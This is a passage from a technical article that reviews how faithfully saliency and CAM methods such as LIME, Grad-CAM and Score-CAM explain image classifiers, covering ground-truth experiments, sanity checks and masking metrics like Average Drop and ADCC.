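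### How a replacement colour can hide an important region

Linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel value $x_u$ by a coefficient $\lambda_u$ and add up the results, have an even simpler limit, and it holds for any kernel width. If $\bar x_u$ is the pixel's value after replacement, the weight of superpixel $j$ is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in j}\lambda_u\,(x_u-\bar x_u).$$

For such classifiers, LIME's weights add up to exactly the change in the classifier's output when every region of the image is replaced. But the weights depend on the difference between the pixels and their replacement, which by default is the region's mean colour. Suppose a classifier responds only to the brightness of one region, with the same coefficient for every pixel in it. Replacing the region with its mean leaves the total brightness unchanged, so LIME gives the region a weight of exactly 0, although the whole decision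 depends on it.

Nonlinear classifiers have the same problem. A patch of clear blue sky looks almost the same after LIME replaces it with its mean colour, so the classifier's output hardly changes, even if the sky is the reason for the prediction "airliner". The shape detector's output also stays the same if the region's mean colour is brighter than the detector's threshold. Superpixel algorithms make this problem more likely because they are designed to group pixels of similar colour. Using black as the replacement avoids this case, but regions that are already black then get a weight of 0. Another option is inpainting, which fills the region with a plausible continuation of its surroundings.

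### From simple classifiers to trained networks

The linear formula also links LIME to integrated gradients, an explanation method that needs access to gradients. A linear function can approximate a trained, nonlinear network between the original image and the fully replaced one. The gradient at the original image is a poor basis for this approximation because it may be saturated. Garreau and Mardaoui plotted the Inception network's output along the straight line between two such images and found completely flat stretches. They therefore average the gradients along the whole line. With these averages as the coefficients $\lambda_u$, the formula above becomes the sum of the integrated gradients over a superpixel.

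If the linear approximation were good, LIME and integrated gradients would pick the same superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this by comparing the top five superpixels from both methods on 1,000 images per network. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared superpixels by the number that appear in either list. It was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a 12-layer one, both on small 32×32 images. On ordinary photographs it fell to 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for Inception. Random choice would give about 0.05. An index of 0.35 means that the lists share between two and three superpixels out of five. They also report that the weights differed considerably. The link between the two methods does not hold for a random forest, because its output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

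A proof that LIME treats linear classifiers correctly is only limited evidence that it explains Inception correctly. A failure on a toy network is more conclusive in one respect, because a single case of Grad-CAM highlighting an area the network doesn't use disproves the claim that it never does so. But it doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks. The results for CAM and HiResCAM apply to trained networks more reliably than either of these, because they follow from the network's architecture and hold for any weights it might learn.

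Draelos and Carin argue that only a proof can show whether an explanation method is faithful to a given type of model. By that standard, no CAM method is known to be faithful to VGG-16. Eshghi and colleagues conclude in their review that no single rule for the weights guarantees causal faithfulness, high resolution, low compute requirements and use on any model all at once. For most networks in use, evidence of faithfulness has to come from experiments.

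## Experiments in which the right answer is known

To test faithfulness against a known answer, researchers control what the classifier can use. For example, they cut a network off from part of the image, or arrange the training data so that only a planted mark predicts the label. Then they check whether the explanation highlights the right place.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "right answer": the features that determine the label in the data and the features that influence the model's prediction. Only the latter can show whether an explanation is faithful, and the two can differ even when a model makes no mistakes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with relevant objects planted both in the centre and near the edge.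 The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects near the edge. A heatmap that left the centre blank would have been right about this network, but a test based on the design of the data would have marked it wrong. The reliability of these experiments therefore depends on how good the evidence is about which features the network uses.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

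Taimeskhanov and colleagues, whose theorem concerned an untrained network, also trained a realistic one whose output cannot depend on the lowest part of the image. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which leaves final feature maps of 14×14 cells, and fixed at zero every weight that connects the bottom nine rows of cells to the first fully connected layer. Convolution carries some information upwards into the remaining rows, so only the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24%) have no influence on the output.

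After training on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network had a top-5 accuracy of 87.0% and a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%. The same network without the block reached 90.4% and 71.5%. The drop in accuracy is small, probably because most ImageNet photographs have their subject in the middle.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues needed test images with something in the blocked strip that a heatmap might wrongly highlight. They made two sets of 100 images, each with one image per animal class. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows come from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another photograph of the same class. Because this leaves an obvious seam, for STACK-GEN they asked an image generator for photographs of one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, then cropped the results so that one animal lay mostly in the strip.

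They scored each heatmap $\Lambda$ by comparing the size of its values in the strip with the size of all its values:

$$\mu(\Lambda)=\frac{\lVert\Lambda_{\text{strip}}\rVert_2}{\lVert\Lambda\rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The correct score is 0. A completely uniform map would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49 when multiplied by 100 as in the table.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
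|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A map with one even colour in the strip and another everywhere else would match Grad-CAM's score if the strip's colour were about 40% as strong as the rest. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which also use one weight per feature map, score little better. EigenCAM, which looks for the dominant pattern in the feature maps regardless of class, coloured the strip more strongly than a uniform map would.

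HiResCAM scores 0 on every image because the gradients in the disconnected rows are zero. But the score counts only colour in those rows, so it does not penalize HiResCAM for also blanking out pixels that can affect the result. A map with a single coloured pixel at the top would also score 0.

The experiment did not include LIME. Hiding a region that lies entirely within the strip cannot change the classifier's output, so with enough samples LIME would give that region a weight close to zero.

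These scores don't measure how much colour Grad-CAM misplaces on ordinary photographs, because every test image had an animal of the right class in the strip, and ordinary classifiers don't ignore the same strip in every picture. But the error can occur without a complete block, as the earlier example with unequal gradients showed.

### Heatmaps from randomized networks

An older test needs much less knowledge of the right answer, because it assumes only that an explanation should change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned weights of an Inception network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the heatmaps with the originals. They also shuffled the labels of several training sets and trained networks on them until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels.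 If a method's heatmaps look the same after either change, they cannot be explaining anything the network learned.

Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, the version that adds fine detail to the coarse heatmap. Their pictures stayed the same even when all the weights were random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any network. This matters because a sharp outline of a bird looks like a very good explanation of the prediction "bird". Plain Grad-CAM passed, as its heatmaps changed with the weights and became more disconnected when the labels were shuffled.

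However, whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on the measure. Under the structural similarity index (SSIM), which rates how alike two pictures look, Grad-CAM's heatmaps from the randomized Inception network stayed about as close to their originals as guided backpropagation's did to theirs.

*Sanity Checks* also drew criticism for its choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label, and guided backpropagation passed. The reason may be that an ordinary photograph often has one prominent object that many different networks respond to, so similar heatmaps from different networks are weaker evidence that the explanation method is faulty.

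Another objection is that the test compares networks, whereas a user usually has one network and wants to know why it chose one class over another. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, made heatmaps for a network's two highest-ranked classes on the same image and compared the top 5% of pixels. For most of the five CAM methods they tested, they could not show that the typical overlap was below one half, and Grad-CAM's two maps were often nearly identical. Both maps may be correct, because the evidence for "terrier" and "poodle" may well be in the same place, but maps this similar can't help a user understand why the network chose "terrier" over "poodle".

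The randomization test can rule out a method that ignores the network, but a method that depends on the network can still misrepresent it. Grad-CAM, for example, passes the test but still colours the blocked strip.

### Planted shortcuts

People often recommend heatmaps for discovering when a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as the snow in the wolf photographs. Researchers can test this by planting a shortcut themselves, but they must then make sure the network uses it. An early benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), pasted objects into scenes and compared networks trained to name the object with networks trained to name the scene. Some explanation methods often highlighted features that mattered little. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue that the supposed right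 answer can be wrong, because a network may rely on either the object or the scene when both predict the label.

Their own solution was to make the labels random. They collected photographs of bird species that classifiers easily confuse and gave each one a positive or negative label with equal probability. Then they altered only the positive pictures, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring a region, so that only the alteration predicts the label. A network that ignores it will be right half the time on average, and its chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images is less than 1 in $10^{43}$. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95%, so these must have used the altered region.

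A correct heatmap should then put nearly all its weight there. None of the five methods tested, which included Grad-CAM and LIME, did so consistently. The best was SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which put an average of 69% of its weight on regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have put 40% of its weight on them.

The networks were ResNet-34s, for which Grad-CAM's values are exact at the level of feature-map cells. However, the last feature maps have only 7×7 cells, and the measure penalises such coarse maps. A Grad-CAM heatmap could highlight the correct corner and still lose much of its score because the highlighted area extends past the edge of the watermark.

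In that experiment the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user does not suspect a shortcut. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut only if adding it to images of other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the class it was planted in. They made the heatmaps with four methods based on pixel gradients. These did not include Grad-CAM or LIME, so the results are only indirect evidence about those two.

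When the hand X-rays contained the tag, the heatmaps were fairly similar to a map that marks only the tag, with SSIM values of 0.65 to 0.81, so someone who already suspected the tag could apparently confirm it. But networks that did not rely on the tag also produced heatmaps that marked it, with SSIM values of 0.46 to 0.61. A heatmap that highlights a suspicious object is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that object. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the user knew about it.

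On X-rays without the tag, the heatmap has no tag to mark. The researchers compared the heatmaps of the tag-reliant network with those of a normal one. For three of the methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the shortcut did change the heatmaps. But a user with only one network has no normal heatmap to compare against.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a classifier with a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. With gradient heatmaps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had told participants about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown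 shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this.

Two newer experiments seem to disagree about whether Grad-CAM can reveal a learned shortcut in images that lack it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a red square to the corner of training photographs of sheep. On a test photograph without the square, which the network misclassified, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep and did not reveal the cause. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to classify images with a white square in the corner as "automobile". Grad-CAM's highest value fell on the square in 100% of marked images and in the same corner in 92% of unmarked ones. The highest value of a plain map of pixel gradients fell there in 56% of unmarked images.

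The sheep result is a single example, while the textbook gives rates over a set of test images. It is also unclear whether the sheep heatmap was wrong. The network made its mistake because the square was missing, and the sheep's body may have raised the score of the wrong class. A heatmap can show that something is missing only by colouring the place where it would have been. Zhou, Booth and colleagues allow for this by accepting colour anywhere an alteration could have appeared, even in images without one.

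### Objects with removable parts

A planted mark tests whether a method finds one decisive feature. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests whether it ranks several features correctly, using cartoon birds with five removable parts: beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of parts. Removing a part and measuring the drop in the class score shows how much the classifier depended on it. When part of an ordinary photograph is removed, the result is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may change because the image is unfamiliar. *FunnyBirds* prevents this by including birds with missing parts in the training set.

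Their scores run from 0 to 1. Completeness measures whether the highlighted parts are enough for the prediction and whether removing them changes it, and it penalises highlighting irrelevant things. Correctness compares how the heatmap ranks the parts with their ranking by actual drop in score, and 0.5 means no correlation. Contrastivity measures whether heatmaps for two different species more strongly highlight the parts that belong to each, and guessing would give 0.5.

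| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, completeness | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM, correctness | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM, contrastivity | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| LIME, completeness | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

LIME has only one row because Hesse and colleagues used its usual display, which either marks a region or doesn't, and so doesn't rank the parts. They entered zeros for the other two scores, which pulls LIME's overall average down to about 0.3. The experiment did not use LIME's weights, so the zeros are not evidence that those weights fail.

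Grad-CAM's correctness of 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.1. The correlation was 0.5 on VGG-16, although no theorem supports Grad-CAM there. Grad-CAM probably did worse on ResNet-50 because that network's last feature maps are coarser and the birds' parts are small. Every method in the study was weak on correctness, and the highest value among 24 combinations of method and network was 0.79.

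The reference ranking comes from removing one part at a time, so it underrates interchangeable parts, like the cat's two ears in the earlier example. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model in which each part acts separately.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into white silhouettes on black and did use LIME's weights. LIME was the best of six methods at separating the bird from the background, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But it had the lowest overlap with the true distribution of importance, 0.29 out of 1, against 0.34 to 0.38 for the others. They conclude that LIME finds the object but not the parts that matter. However, LIME did best on their remaining measure of the same distribution, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so its ranking depends on the measure used.

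The good result is also less impressive than it looks, because LIME replaced hidden regions with black in this experiment and the background was already black. Hiding a piece of background therefore changed nothing, so LIME had to give it almost no weight whatever the classifier was doing. The birds were all white, so the superpixel algorithm had no colour differences to help it separate a beak from a body. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM.

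Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They used the same backgrounds for every class, so that only the shape could predict the label, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy. They defined the correct map as every pixel of the shape. However, a network might recognize a triangle from one corner, and a heatmap that marked only that corner would then lose points even though it was accurate. They built the dataset mainly to check the masking scores that researchers use on ordinary photographs. The popular Average Drop score agreed least with the known answers.

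### What carries over to ordinary classifiers

Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a 17-layer convolutional network by hand, so that what it computes is known. The network counts the pixels of each colour and names the most common one. Every coloured pixel therefore matters equally. Pixels of rival colours lower the probability of the chosen class, which Grad-CAM cannot show because of its ReLU. A network designed by hand may be quite unlike a trained one, so Zhang and colleagues treat the experiment as a check that can expose a bad method. A method that fails cannot be faithful on every network of that type, but one that passes may still fail on another.

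Hesse and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods changed from one network to another, even within one artificial dataset. Making the images more realistic with photographic backgrounds and textured parts hardly changed the results, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. Hesse and colleagues still recommend testing on natural images as well, as do Miró-Nicolau and colleagues.

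Planted shortcuts are probably easier to find than natural ones. In a relabelled dataset, the watermark alone predicts the label, and it stays within a known region. A real classifier may combine a shortcut with legitimate features and rely on it in only some of its decisions. A method that finds planted shortcuts may therefore still miss natural ones, but if it misses planted shortcuts, there is little reason to trust it to find natural ones.

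Findings about errors carry over best from synthetic images to real ones when the cause of the error is known. Grad-CAM uses a single weight per feature map and a coarse grid on photographs as well as on cartoon birds, so the errors these cause can occur on both. Their frequency may differ between kinds of image, though, so Grad-CAM's correctness of 0.75 on FunnyBirds is not an estimate of its correctness on X-rays.

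## Masking tests of improved CAM methods

For ordinary photographs and classifiers, the correct explanation is not known, so researchers test explanations by masking. They hide parts of the image and record how the probability of the predicted class changes. They assume the probability will fall if they hide what the classifier used and will hardly change otherwise. Masking needs no annotations or specially built data, and much of the evidence for newer CAM methods comes from it.

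### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes pixels in the order in which the heatmap ranks them, most important first. If $p_0$ is the probability for the full image and $p_i$ the probability after $i$ of $n$ equal steps, the score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{Deletion}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{i-1}+p_i}{2}.$$

In a deletion test, removing the pixels that a good heatmap ranks highest makes the probability fall early, so a lower score is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. It uses the same formula, but a higher score is better.

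We can use the dog photograph from the explanation of LIME as an example, assuming that its head, body and background regions are equally large and that we remove one region per step.

| Order of removal | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| head, body, background | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| body, head, background | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
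| background, body, head | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

In the top row, the three steps have average heights of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, and their mean is 0.30. For insertion in the same order, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.90, and the same calculation gives 0.67. Both tests use only the order in which the heatmap ranks the parts, so a heatmap that rates the head at 300 and the body at 2 gets the same score as one that rates them at 3 and 2.

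Since a masked image is unlike the training data, the predicted class probability may fall even if the evidence for the class is still visible. A heatmap whose masking breaks the image into odd fragments could therefore score better on deletion than one that marks the evidence. Hesse and colleagues could train on birds with missing parts, but this isn't possible when testing an existing classifier.

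### Average Drop and Increase in Confidence

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, proposed a simpler test that masks each image only once. They scale the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and multiply the image by it, so that highlighted areas stay visible and the rest goes dark. Let $Y_i$ be the probability of the class for the full image $i$, and $O_i$ the probability for the masked one. Over $N$ images,

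$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i},\qquad \text{Increase in Confidence}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[O_i>Y_i].$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%. Increase in Confidence (also called Average Increase) is the percentage of images for which the masked version gets a higher probability than the original, which can happen when the background was distracting. A low Average Drop and a high Increase in Confidence are good. Unlike deletion, both measures depend on the heatmap's values as well as their order, because a pixel rated 0.5 stays half visible.

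### Grad-CAM++: weighting gradients by position

The method that Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this way addresses a problem with Grad-CAM, which averages gradients over each feature map and so gives little weight to maps that respond to small parts of an object. In their example, three feature maps of 80 cells each respond to a different part of an object, one on 15 cells, one on 4 and one on 2. The gradient is 1 at every active cell and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest part almost disappears from the heatmap, although each of its cells matters as much as any active cell in the other maps. One of two dogs in a photograph can almost disappear in the same way.

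Grad-CAM++ works as follows.

1. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient $g^k_{ij}$ of the class score at every cell of every feature map.
2. Each cell with a nonzero gradient gets a coefficient, $a^k_{ij}=1/(2+g^k_{ij}\,T_k)$, where $T_k$ is the sum of all values in map $k$.
3. The weight of the map is $w_k=\sum_{i,j}a^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$, so negative gradients do not count.
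4. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, followed by a ReLU, as in Grad-CAM.

The coefficient comes from second and third derivatives, and takes this simple form when the remaining layers are linear or ReLUs and the explained quantity is the exponential of the class score. The exponential also multiplies all the weights by a common factor, which rescaling removes. In the example, with active cells equal to 1, the weights become 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. These are much closer together than Grad-CAM's weights, though the idealized version of the example that Chattopadhyay and colleagues use to motivate the method makes them equal.

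Grad-CAM++'s correction introduces an error on a network with global average pooling, where Grad-CAM is exact before its ReLU. On such a network, Grad-CAM++ gives a map with a positive classifier weight $w$ and mean value $m$ a weight of $w/(2+wm)$, and it gives a map with a negative classifier weight 0. Since $wm$ is the map's contribution to the class score, Grad-CAM++ most strongly scales down the maps that contributed most and ignores those that lowered the score.

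On the ImageNet validation images with VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ did better than Grad-CAM on both Average Drop (36.8% against 46.6%) and Increase in Confidence (17.1% against 13.4%). On Pascal VOC 2007, a smaller collection of photographs, Grad-CAM++ again did better on Average Drop (19.5% against 28.5%) but worse on Increase in Confidence (19.0% against 21.4%). Chattopadhyay and colleagues nonetheless present the second experiment as further support for their method.

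### Score-CAM: each feature map as a mask

Wang and colleagues argue in *Score-CAM* that gradients can rank feature maps wrongly. They show a photograph in which the map with the highest Grad-CAM weight of three, when used as a mask, raised the class score least. Their method uses that masking result directly:

1. Run the image through the network and take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
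2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image by the rescaled map, run the result through the network, and subtract the output for a baseline image from the output for the class.
4. Use these differences as weights, add up the maps and apply a ReLU.

The paper is inconsistent about which output to use in step 3. Its text uses the probability, while its algorithm listing uses the class score and then applies a softmax to the differences for all the maps. The choice affects the heatmap. In a picture of a dog and a cat, the heatmap for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals when the weights came from class scores, but picked out the cat when they came from probabilities.

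Wang and colleagues ran their tests with VGG-16 on 2,000 random ImageNet validation images. They also blanked out half of each image's pixels to measure Average Drop and Increase in Confidence, and changed 1% of the pixels at each step of the deletion and insertion tests.

| | Average Drop (low is good) | Increase in Confidence (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
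| Grad-CAM | 47.8 | 19.6 | 0.089 | 0.357 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5 | 18.9 | 0.082 | 0.346 |
| Score-CAM | 31.5 | 30.6 | 0.077 | 0.386 |

Score-CAM has the best result in every column, but the two left-hand columns are weak evidence that it is better. Score-CAM finds its weights by multiplying the image by a map and measuring the output for the class, and Average Drop tests the heatmap in the same way. A method that gives more weight to maps that do well as masks tends to produce a heatmap that does well as a mask. Score-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM is 34% on Average Drop but 13% on deletion and 8% on insertion, which are less similar to the way it finds its weights. The scales differ, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

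If a faithful heatmap is defined as one that preserves the output when used as a mask, Score-CAM is a sensible way to get one. Average Drop then only confirms that Score-CAM does what it was designed to do, so the evidence for faithfulness has to come from other tests. In one such test, on the network with a blocked strip, Score-CAM put only slightly less colour on the unused area than Grad-CAM did.

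### Ablation-CAM: removing one feature map at a time

Ablation-CAM, by Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, also avoids gradients, but it intervenes inside the network and leaves the image alone:

1. Run the image through the network and record the class score $y$.
2. Set every value of feature map $k$ to zero, run the remaining layers, and record the new score $y_k$.
3. Give the map the weight $(y-y_k)/y$, the share of the score that was lost.
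4. Repeat for all maps, then add them up with these weights and apply a ReLU.

This is further from what Average Drop measures, so the circularity objection is weaker. The method computes its weights without running the network on blacked-out photographs, although a set of feature maps with one missing may be just as unusual an input for the later layers.

With global average pooling, however, Ablation-CAM's weights share LIFT-CAM's flaw of counting each map's activation twice. On VGG-16 the weights were close to Shapley values, but Ablation-CAM did little better than Grad-CAM on the blocked strip. Accurate weights for whole feature maps therefore do not seem to guarantee that the heatmap shows accurately where the evidence was.

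### An empty explanation with an almost perfect score

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) describes a much more basic problem with Average Drop. It introduces Fake-CAM, a heatmap that is 1 everywhere except the top-left pixel, which is 0. The heatmap is the same for every image and class, so it explains nothing. Multiplying a photograph by it leaves the photograph almost unchanged, so the probability hardly drops.

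They compared it with real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the last convolutional layer of six networks. The table shows the results for two of the networks, in percent.

| | Average Drop (low is good) | Increase in Confidence (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Complexity (low is good) | ADCC (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VGG-16** | | | | | | |
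| Fake-CAM | 0.2 | 45.5 | 32.9 | 35.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.4 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 19.6 | 15.7 | 53.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.9 | 20.1 | 8.8 | 36.6 | 26.3 | 75.7 |
| Score-CAM | 26.1 | 24.8 | 9.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 | 81.7 |
| **ResNet-50** | | | | | | |
| Fake-CAM | 0.4 | 47.5 | 38.1 | 38.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 33.0 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 48.5 | 22.2 | 75.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.8 | 40.6 | 14.1 | 53.5 | 44.0 | 75.9 |
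| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 46.0 | 13.3 | 54.2 | 42.1 | 78.1 |

Fake-CAM had the lowest Average Drop on all six networks. It also had the highest Increase in Confidence on four of them, while Score-CAM had the highest on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Deletion clearly identifies Fake-CAM as a poor explanation. Insertion is less reliable, since Fake-CAM scored better than Grad-CAM on VGG-16. All but one of the pixels in Fake-CAM's map have the same value, so the software restores them in an arbitrary order, possibly row by row. Large intact strips of a photograph may be easier to recognize than scattered pieces.

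Cai also uses an inverted version of Average Drop. It hides what the heatmap highlights, and a large loss of confidence counts as good. Fake-CAM would do very well on this measure too, because its inverted mask blacks out everything except one pixel. Cai warns that such measures may not fully capture how well a CAM method explains a decision.

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is the worst of the three real methods on all four masking tests, even though its values before the ReLU are the exact contributions of the cells to the class score and those of the other two methods are not. The algebra divides the class score among cells of the last feature maps, whereas the tests remove pixels, each of which affects many cells, and measure a probability that also depends on rival classes. A masking test can therefore rank an exact map below an inexact one even if both the algebra and the measurements are correct.

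### ADCC: penalizing large heatmaps

Poppi and colleagues' remedy is to combine Average Drop with two other quantities. Complexity is the average value of the heatmap, so it is close to 100% for Fake-CAM. For coherency, they multiply the image by its heatmap, compute a second heatmap from the result, and take the correlation between the two, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The combined score, ADCC, is a harmonic mean:

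$$\text{ADCC}=3\left(\frac1{\text{Coherency}}+\frac1{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac1{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}.$$

A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the parts are 0.692, 0.844 and 0.336, and their harmonic mean is 0.535. For Fake-CAM, the second part is almost zero, so the harmonic mean is too.

ADCC changes the rankings considerably. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's Average Drop is nearly four times Score-CAM's, but their ADCC scores are close, at 75.3 for Grad-CAM and 78.1 for Score-CAM. Much of Score-CAM's apparent advantage came from highlighting a larger area, because its heatmaps, like those of Grad-CAM++, are almost twice as bright on average as Grad-CAM's. On ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101, Grad-CAM has the best ADCC and Score-CAM the second best. On VGG-16, Score-CAM keeps its lead because its drop is far smaller than Grad-CAM's and its heatmaps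 are only slightly brighter.

*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) criticizes two components of ADCC, complexity and coherency, and argues that combining them inherits their limitations. Neither tests whether a heatmap shows what the classifier used. Fake-CAM gets 100% coherency because its heatmap never changes. Scoring complexity assumes that the evidence occupies a small part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that labels sepia photographs "retro". A correct heatmap for one of these photographs would cover the whole picture and get an ADCC of zero.

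Domeniconi and colleagues also found that an uninformative heatmap can score well on ADCC. Their HalfCAM is 0.5 at every pixel except for one 0 and one 1. Masking with it darkens the photograph almost evenly to half its brightness, which may not change a classifier's output much. If the probability did not fall at all and the second heatmap matched the first, HalfCAM's ADCC would be $3/(1+2+1)=0.75$, practically the same as Grad-CAM's on ResNet-50. In their tests on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's ADCC was comparable to those of real methods.

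### ScoreCAM++: squashing the feature maps

The size of heatmaps also matters for judging ScoreCAM++, which Mitra, Sukul and colleagues introduced in *Reliable or Deceptive?* (2024) and later presented at a workshop as *ScoreCAM++* (2025). It differs from Score-CAM only in how it rescales the feature maps. Score-CAM stretches every map to run from 0 to 1, whereas ScoreCAM++ applies the function tanh, which leaves small values almost unchanged and pushes large ones towards 1. It applies tanh twice, before using the enlarged maps as masks and again when adding them up.

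Mitra and colleagues argue that this separates important from unimportant areas more sharply. That is true between maps, because a map whose largest value is 0.2 still has a maximum of about 0.2 after tanh, while Score-CAM would stretch it to 1. Within a strongly active map, the effect is the opposite. If the values run from 0 to 10, a cell with a value of 2 becomes 0.2 under Score-CAM's rescaling but 0.96 under tanh, where the peak is about 1, so the mask lets through more of the image.

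Their results on 2,000 ImageNet images, in percent, were as follows.

| | ResNet-18, Average Drop | ResNet-18, Increase in Confidence | VGG-19, Average Drop | VGG-19, Increase in Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.77 | 28.45 | 12.51 | 28.85 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 9.98 | 26.30 | 13.87 | 23.95 |
| XGrad-CAM | 9.75 | 28.60 | 11.43 | 30.95 |
| Score-CAM | 8.48 | 31.15 | 12.75 | 26.75 |
| ScoreCAM++ | 4.17 | 43.75 | 7.28 | 38.25 |

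ScoreCAM++ wins by a wide margin. Mitra and colleagues' only other measure is the percentage of images on which each method has the smallest drop, so their evaluation does not penalize heatmaps that cover too much. Some of the gain may come from larger or brighter heatmaps rather than better explanations, and the published comparison cannot separate the two. The circularity objection to Score-CAM also applies here.

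The older methods also rank differently in different experiments. On VGG-19, Score-CAM does slightly worse than Grad-CAM on both measures, although it was far ahead on VGG-16 in experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Poppi and colleagues. XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM with different gradient weights, is second best here on VGG-19, but it had the worst Average Drop of any method, 73.8%, in Poppi and colleagues' test on VGG-16.

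Results disagree even with the same network and dataset. On VGG-16 and ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report almost equal insertion scores for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ (0.357 and 0.346), while Poppi and colleagues report 19.6% and 36.6%. Differences in how the software removes pixels, rescales heatmaps or selects the layer are more plausible causes than the number of images, which is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Comparing scores across papers is therefore not very informative. Eshghi and colleagues want future papers to state such settings on a standard card.

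### ROAD: less artificial removal

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", is a 2022 test that deals with the unfamiliar look of masked images. It fills each removed area with a noisy blend of its surroundings instead of black. It also removes pixels in both directions, most important first and least important first, and compares the results. If $p^{\text{least}}_k$ and $p^{\text{most}}_k$ are the probabilities after removing a fraction $k$ of the pixels in each order, then

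$$\text{ROAD}=\frac1{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\left(p^{\text{least}}_k-p^{\text{most}}_k\right),$$

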